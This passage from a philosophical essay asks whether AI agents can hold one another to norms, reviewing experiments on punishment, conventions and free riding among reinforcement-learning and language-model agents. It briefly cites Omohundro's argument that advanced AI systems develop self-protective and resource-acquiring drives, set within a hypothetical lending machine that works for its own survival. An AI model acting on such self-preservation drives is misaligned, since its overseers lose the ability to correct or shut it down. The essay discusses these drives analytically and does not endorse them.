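It is harder to say whether machines could grant standing to one another. A hotel's AI purchasing agent might order 500 chairs from a factory's AI sales agent for Friday, and the chairs might arrive on Monday. The purchasing agent cites the agreed date and refuses to pay in full. The sales agent admits the breach and offers 5% off, and other agents check the record before dealing with the factory. Judging by their behaviour, these agents track commitments and answer to each other for them. Fenoglio would say that they are only exchanging signals until a person at the hotel or the factory takes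 those signals up, and says the same about conventions that researchers have observed among language models.

Fenoglio bases this on Wittgenstein's point that nothing about an isolated individual settles whether they are following a rule correctly, because correctness requires a shared practice. But the purchasing agents aren't isolated, and Wittgenstein's point doesn't require the others in the practice to be human. The first people to make promises had no earlier scorekeepers to admit them, either. If they could give each other standing by treating each other as having it, we need a further reason to think machines couldn't.

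Fenoglio argues that an agent can undertake a commitment only if it is open to sanctions and bears the consequences when others no longer take its word. The sales agent may lose orders, but it isn't obvious that this is bad for the agent itself.

### Computers don't give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He was writing about language, and argued that only a being that cares about who it is can care about guilt or self-respect, and so understand a story about them. Applied to expectations, the argument goes like this:

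1. A being holds someone to a standard only if it matters to that being whether they meet it.
2. Nothing matters to a computer.
3. So a computer may detect a breach, but it doesn't hold anyone to anything.

The tenant who didn't mind when the landlord painted the hallway late supports the first premise. For the second, Véliz quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who says that without feeling, all of an agent's options would be "on an equal footing". That isn't literally true of machines, since Car A ranked waiting above going once B had cut in twice. Véliz's point must be that ranking options isn't the same as caring about them. This is plausible, since a calculator can also determine which of two numbers is larger without caring about either.

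Self-preservation looks more like caring. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced systems will develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Véliz objects that the word "drive" suggests a felt urge, when these behaviors are only means to an end.

Even a very large stake in being repaid would not give a machine a stake in the borrower keeping the promise, which it would need in order to have a normative expectation. Suppose Railton's lending machine pays for its own computing and shuts down for good if it runs out of money, so that repayment matters a great deal to its survival. If an insurer covered the whole loss when a borrower defaulted, a machine that only wanted to survive would have nothing left to complain about. A human lender would be glad of the money but might still want the borrower to admit to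 having cheated.

Such a stake need not involve the machine's own interests. A modern reader with no personal interest in the Dreyfus case can still be indignant about it because they care about how the French army treated him. This concern affects what they notice, remember, and would give up to put it right. A machine with a similar concern would keep asking the borrower for an acknowledgement after the insurer had paid, even if it had to give up something small to do so and nobody else would ever hear about it. It would do the same for another lender, and it would stop if it learned that the borrower had been in a coma.

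A machine that did all this but felt nothing might still care, depending on what caring means. A father with severe depression may feel nothing for weeks and still get up every afternoon to collect his daughter from school, because he told her he would be there. It would be odd to say that he doesn't care whether he keeps his word. Véliz could answer that his concern depends on the love and worry he has felt in the past. Perhaps it does, but that returns to the first argument's question of whether a being that has never felt anything can value something. If giving a damn means feeling something, Haugeland's charge adds little to the argument from resentment. If it means having a lasting concern that guides attention and action, engineers might be able to build a machine that has it.

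### Present systems and possible machines

The argument from feeling applies to present systems if they have no conscious experiences, as Chai and Railton think likely. The argument from caring applies to any system that wants other people's compliance only as a means to something else, such as Car A and many trading and bidding programs. Language models are harder to classify because nobody can tell from their training what, if anything, they care about. The argument from standing has some force against all these systems, since no court currently lets a language model collect a debt in its own name, though the law could change.

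Semler thinks that a machine could be a moral agent without consciousness, but argues that existing language models and reinforcement-learning systems have no mental states and only minimal moral competence. A system without mental states couldn't believe that anyone had wronged it. Semler's thesis dates from January 2025, and AI systems have become far better at reasoning since then, so the judgement about competence may be out of date. The claim about mental states is less sensitive to progress, because it depends on what a mental state is.

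Sarma and Fenoglio both say that their conclusions hold however capable machines become, but neither rules out every machine. Sarma rules out only systems in which maximising a score determines every step, and calls it an open engineering question whether a different design could work. Fenoglio rules out a machine that tries to acquire standing on its own, but not one that enters a suitable institution.

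Véliz comes closest to excluding every machine, by suggesting that feeling may need a biological body, with a heart that beats faster and skin that sweats. Ruling out all machines on these grounds would require defending two claims, that only living bodies can feel and that only beings able to feel can make demands. Véliz puts forward the first only as a possibility, and Smith and Vickers reject it. The example of the customer who complained calmly about the warped table doesn't settle the second, because that customer was still able to feel.

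## Experiments on norms among machine agents

Engineers can build agents that enforce rules, and researchers have recorded what such agents do when another agent breaks one. The results are easy to overinterpret, because an agent that punishes cheats may be holding them to a standard or may only have learned that punishing brings rewards. The question for each experiment is whether an agent that only made predictions would have behaved the same way.

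### Agents that learned to punish

The early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts by acting more or less at random and learns to repeat whatever earns it reward. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, had agents forage for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison worked slowly, so an agent that fell ill had trouble learning which berry had caused it. Agents did better when the poisonous berries were taboo, meaning other agents punished anyone who ate them. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped the agents learn to punish and to comply faster and more reliably, presumably because it gave them more practice at both.

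A pure predictor would obey both taboos, since it only has to learn that punishment follows eating certain berries. The agents' punishing is more interesting, because eating the harmless berry hurt nobody. But the agents hadn't worked out for themselves that eating it was wrong. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) reports that the researchers wrote the classification of violations by hand in the 2022 version of the experiment.

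Vinitsky and colleagues wanted agents to learn the rules from one another. Each agent could punish a nearby agent by firing a beam that froze it for 25 time steps, and every agent had access to the record of who had punished whom. Each agent used this record to train a neural network classifier that estimated how likely the group was to punish a given act. An agent that fired the beam got a bonus if its classifier put that likelihood at 50% or more, and otherwise lost twice the bonus.

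In one game, the agents planted red, green or blue berries, which grew faster the more the group stuck to one colour. Half of the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. Groups with the classifier and bonus came closer to agreeing on a colour and earned more. They didn't punish noticeably more than other groups, so the improvement came from *whom* they punished. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, and so resembled the women in Bicchieri's veil example.

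The classifier encodes something close to a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense, and that expectation is a prediction. The motive to enforce comes from the bonus. If the engineers had reversed the bonus, agents with the same beliefs about the group would have earned rewards for punishing what the group approved of.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after the first 50 million steps. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then got worse. One possible reason is that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as disapproved of. People, by contrast, still know that arson is wrong after a year without seeing any. The agents with fixed classifiers were "not learning" in Luhmann's sense, but only because the researchers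 had switched the classifiers' learning off.

Agents can also learn rules without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred norms by watching experienced agents, complied with those norms, and maintained them as the population changed. A predictor therefore seems well able to learn what a rule requires. By design, the experiments did not address why an agent would want to comply.

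### Names that caught on

Most of the recent experiments use language models, which have already been trained on a vast amount of human writing about rules and blame. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether a population of these models would settle on a convention. The program repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five interactions and weren't told that they belonged to a group.

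With three of the four models, the whole population was using one name by the fifteenth round; the oldest model took longer. Populations of 200 agents also settled on a single name. In a version with two names, agents kept their first choice 99.4% of the time when it matched their partner's and switched 97.3% of the time when it didn't.

Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority of agents that always used a name different from the established one. Once the minority was large enough, the other agents adopted its name. The size required depended on the model and on which name was established.

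A pure predictor would have done everything the agents did in this experiment, because the prompt asked each model to *predict* a player's next choice and the program used the prediction as the agent's move. This is about as close to Lewis's conventions as an experiment can get. The committed minority won because the other agents treated its persistence as information. They couldn't have complained, since they could output only a letter. Human conventions can also tip when a committed minority is large enough, around 25% in one set of experiments, so the tipping doesn't show that norms were absent. A simple extension would let the agents send messages, to see whether they reproach the minority before giving in.

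### Free riders

Agents have more reason to object to a free rider than to an agent that chooses an unusual letter. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 language-model agents play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. If all four put in everything, each gets 16 tokens. If one keeps all its tokens while the others put in all of theirs, it gets 22 and they get 12 each.

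Unlike most researchers in this area, Muralidharan and colleagues also asked the agents about their expectations. After each round, each agent privately reported what contribution it thought was typical and what it thought was socially acceptable. They meant the second report to capture a normative expectation, though it is a simpler judgement than Bicchieri's second-order belief. The agents came to agree on both, but more closely on what was typical.

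Asking the questions raised contributions with all four models, by between 0.6 and 1.4 tokens. Agents also tended to move their next contribution towards the amount they had called typical and the amount they had called acceptable. The acceptable amount had the larger effect in the main analysis (0.21 against 0.17), but the typical amount had a slightly larger effect in an appendix (0.19 against 0.18), so it is hard to say which matters more.

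Each agent saw its own earlier answers before it chose again, and had instructions to consider "what seems to be expected in the group". An agent that followed these instructions would drift towards its stated norm without holding anyone to it. The agents did give low contributors poor ratings, but they knew from the prompt that ratings would affect whom they played with later, which gives even a purely selfish agent a reason to rate free riders poorly.

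Other studies let agents punish. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a public goods game with models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which are small and by now old. The chance to punish makes human players contribute more, but it didn't have that effect on these agents. Most sizes of the model aimed their punishments at contributors, which makes no sense as deterrence or as a complaint. Without punishment, human contributions in the comparison data fell by about 0.9 tokens a round as people saw others free-ride. The models' contributions generally stayed flat or rose, so these agents weren't very good at predicting what other players would do either.

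Agents that can talk produce something that looks more like a norm. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents developed metanorms, rules for punishing those who fail to punish, through dialogue. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents chose whom to punish and proposed norms for their group. DeepSeek-R1 soon revised its proposals about how hard everyone should work, while GPT-4o hardly changed its own. But the prompts had told the agents to be altruistic or selfish, and in a repeated game even a selfish agent can gain from making the others cooperate.

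### Paying to punish someone you will never meet again

One-shot games take that gain away. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran each of several models through a set of such games 100 times. In some, the model could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate, either with the model itself or with somebody else. These are the results for three of the four model families, with a reasoning model second in each pair:

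| Model | Cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma | Punished on its own behalf | Punished on another's behalf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 16 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 3 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 79 | 100 |

Car A would have scored zero in both punishment columns, because it never gives anything up for a sanction that brings it no benefit. So these models weren't behaving like an agent that punishes only to deter.

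The differences between the columns are odd. GPT-4o nearly always punished on behalf of a stranger but rarely on its own behalf, as if it were capable of indignation but not resentment. It looks a little like the deferential wife. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated, yet it always punished players who had let someone else down. We would call a person who did both a hypocrite, but no single agent did both, because each trial was a separate conversation.

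Unlike car A, a language model might be an *imitator*, which predicts what a person would say or do in its position and then does the same. When people write about someone who cheats a stranger, they usually condemn the cheater, so an imitator will condemn and punish as well, whether or not it gains anything. DeepSeek-R1's results would make sense if it had learned both the textbook answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is to defect, and the usual moral of a story about unfairness.

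In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied punishment on another's behalf in more detail, comparing 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 people. One player split 30 points with another, who had to accept. The split was equal or favoured the first player, from 16–14 up to 20–10. An observer with 10 points could then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the first player's earnings to nothing. Every round involved new players, so the observer couldn't hope for better treatment next time.

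The models punished more than people did, and the price of punishing affected their decisions less. People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models tolerated 15–15 but punished 16–14 nearly as readily as 20–10. Punishing a 16–14 split meant wiping out 16 points because someone took one more than their share. A person who did that would seem to be applying a rule rather than responding to how badly anyone had behaved. Models also vary a good deal. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a similar game and found that several models punished at close to human rates, while Qwen-2.5 rarely punished.

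Liu and colleagues also asked their agents to rate how they felt, on a scale from −100 to 100. In three of the four models, negative ratings were more strongly associated with punishment than they were in people. When the researchers left the question out, the models punished less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use emotion-like states to decide. That may be right, but there is a simpler possible explanation. After writing a rating of −80, a model is more likely to write "punish" because it fits the preceding text. Each agent also had a persona copied from a human participant, including that person's score for sensitivity to injustice, which may have encouraged punishment. And the points were worth nothing to the models, so they gave up nothing of value by punishing.

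### Complaints on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for language-model agents, launched in January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with topic-based communities, except that people can only watch. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a month of activity by 148,000 agents. During that month, many agents began posting short blocks of code to trade a token called mbc-20, and on 9 February these posts made up 96% of the total.

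Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood in communities unrelated to token trading. Of these, 305 were complaints, including one that read "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is a data format). Complaints came from 21 of the 30 communities that had received the spam and discussed it, and from 30 of the 60 that had discussed it without receiving any.

The complaints from those 30 may express annoyance rather than indignation on behalf of others, since an agent can see spam in its general feed even if its own community is clean. A complaint about a nuisance also isn't yet a demand. About two thirds of posts on Moltbook got no comments, and agents rarely replied to replies, so most of these agents weren't arguing with the spammers or waiting for an answer.

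Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how agents respond to instructions, such as a post telling others to run a program. Posts with instructions drew a larger share of replies classified as norm enforcement. Manik and Wang identified these replies by keywords, which include "unsafe" and "risky" as well as "against rules". But one would expect an agent that tracks risk to warn others about an unsafe program, so only the replies that cite a rule suggest anything more. The study doesn't count those replies separately.

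It's also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from the agents themselves, since people set them up and can give them instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a study by Riegler and Gautam that found coordinated networks of bots on the site.

### Predicting other people's anger

A model can know a lot about resentment without feeling it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Bicchieri (2026), measured that knowledge. They took 450 everyday situations in which someone breaks a norm, such as by wearing a friend's underwear, and asked 871 people how the offender and various observers would feel, what the observers would do, and what they *should* do. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

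People expected much less punishment than the models predicted. When the observer was a stranger, people chose "do nothing" 60% of the time, compared with 22% for family and close friends. They expected relatives and close friends to confront the offender far more often than strangers. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation, and their predictions were worst for strangers. They also largely failed to account for the shame or guilt that people close to an offender may feel. The models did worse on what observers should do than on what observers would do, except when the observer was a stranger.

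The mistakes about strangers matter because they concern standing, the right to object. A stranger who sees a man being rude to his sister may think he is wrong and still feel that it is none of their business. The models seem to have learned that people condemn such behaviour without fully learning who has the right to object to it.

Still, better scores wouldn't show that a model holds anyone to a norm. The task is to make predictions about other people, so a model could get a perfect score just by predicting well. Bad scores don't show that a model holds no one to norms either, since many people misjudge how their colleagues will react to an insult but still resent insults.

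We might learn more by looking inside a model than by asking it questions. Liu and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that researchers can try to interpret. If researchers found a pattern that became active at unfair splits, and the model punished more when they strengthened it, the pattern would help to *cause* the punishment. It could then be a functional equivalent of anger in at least that respect. It wouldn't follow that the model feels anything. Nor would it follow that the anger is the model's own, since a model also needs to represent anger to write an angry letter for a customer. It would be more telling if the pattern faded when the model learned of a good excuse but not when it learned only that the damage had been repaired. The tenant's resentment about the smoke changed in this way.

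### What people expect of machines

A partnership also depends on what people think machines are allowed to do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were, paying them extra for matching the most common answer. In the first experiment, either a person or a language model acting for a person divided £10 with someone else. Participants rated an equal split as best in both cases, but they rated most choices, including the equal split, as less appropriate when the model made them. For the equal split, the difference was about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

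The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both sides with nothing. People rated a rejection by a language model about as appropriate as one by a person. Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that people would object to a machine turning down a human's offer, because punishing unfairness seems like a job for a moral agent. However, people thought it more acceptable to reject an offer from a model than one from a person, mainly when the offer was generous. Perhaps they are suspicious of a machine that gives away most of its owner's money.

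So people seem willing to let machines enforce fairness. But the model in these games always acted for someone else, like the debt collector, so a stingy offer to it hurts the person it represents. A useful follow-up would have the model play on its own behalf, like Railton's lending machine, and ask whether the other player *owes* it a fair offer. Because the method measures what people think others consider appropriate, the follow-up would also need to ask what they themselves consider appropriate.

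### A test with nothing to gain

None of these experiments separates wrongdoing from everything that usually comes with it. The game that Liu and colleagues used comes closest, since punishing brought no future benefit, but every unfair split in it was deliberate and none came with an excuse. A better test would separately vary whether punishing brings a future benefit, whether the unfair split is deliberate, and whether it comes with an excuse.

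Suppose an agent has 10 units of computing time for a task of its own. It buys some data from another agent, and the data never arrives. An insurer has already refunded the price. The buyer can let the matter go, spend one unit on asking the seller for an explanation, or spend one unit on fining the seller. Nobody else will find out what it does, and it will remember nothing afterwards. The researcher then changes what happened, and in some versions gives the two agents a future together. Different kinds of agents should respond differently:

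| What happened | An agent that responds to wrongdoing | An agent that responds to risk | An agent that responds to surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The seller kept the money on purpose and is closing down for good | Objects | Does nothing | Objects |
| The same, but the buyer had predicted it | Objects | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| A flood destroyed the seller's data, and more floods are likely | Accepts the excuse | Avoids the seller, or fines it if that would help | Objects |
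| A rival unexpectedly but fairly bought the only copy, and will do so again | Has no complaint | Fines the rival if that would scare it off | Objects |

It would also help to have the buyer watch the seller cheat a stranger, or a competitor whose loss benefits the buyer. In another version, the stranger could release the seller from the deal before the delivery date. An agent that understands the claim is the stranger's should then drop the matter, even though the data never arrives. The researcher should also have the agent break a deal itself, to see whether it offers to make amends and accepts a fine as fair. Finally, the seller could apologise and send the data. An agent that wanted an acknowledgement would then have what it asked for, but one following a rule about fining late sellers would still fine the seller.

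People should take the same test, because they may do worse than one would hope. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human norm enforcement is very simple. Unexpected behaviour feels unpleasant, and people who feel bad are less friendly to whoever is in front of them. If so, people will sometimes object in the surprise cases too, and it would be unfair to fail a machine for the same mistakes.

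A machine that passed the test would not be a deterrer like car A or an agent that merely dislikes surprises, but it could still be an imitator. Novels, court reports and advice columns often describe people who accept excuses, forgive after an apology and get angry when strangers are mistreated. A model trained on them can predict what a reasonable person would do in each version of the test.

A researcher could narrow this down by inventing rules that appear in no book, as Rakoczy and colleagues did with daxing, and testing whether the agent applies them with the right excuses and exemptions. The researcher could also compare what an agent does with what it predicts people would do. If a model wrongly predicts that strangers will confront every offender, and also confronts every offender when it is the stranger, its conduct probably comes from its picture of human behaviour.

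But children also learn how to blame from the people around them, and nobody concludes that their complaints are fake. Whether the agent now has a standard matters more than where it learned it. One sign that it has one would be that the standard survives a change of role. An agent instructed to play an easy-going trader who never minds being cheated will probably stop objecting. But a shop assistant whose manager says to let late payments go will also stop objecting, while still thinking that the customers ought to pay. The researcher could ask the agent, outside the role, whether the seller did anything wrong. It would probably say yes, but so would an agent that only imitates blame, so the answer wouldn't distinguish between them.
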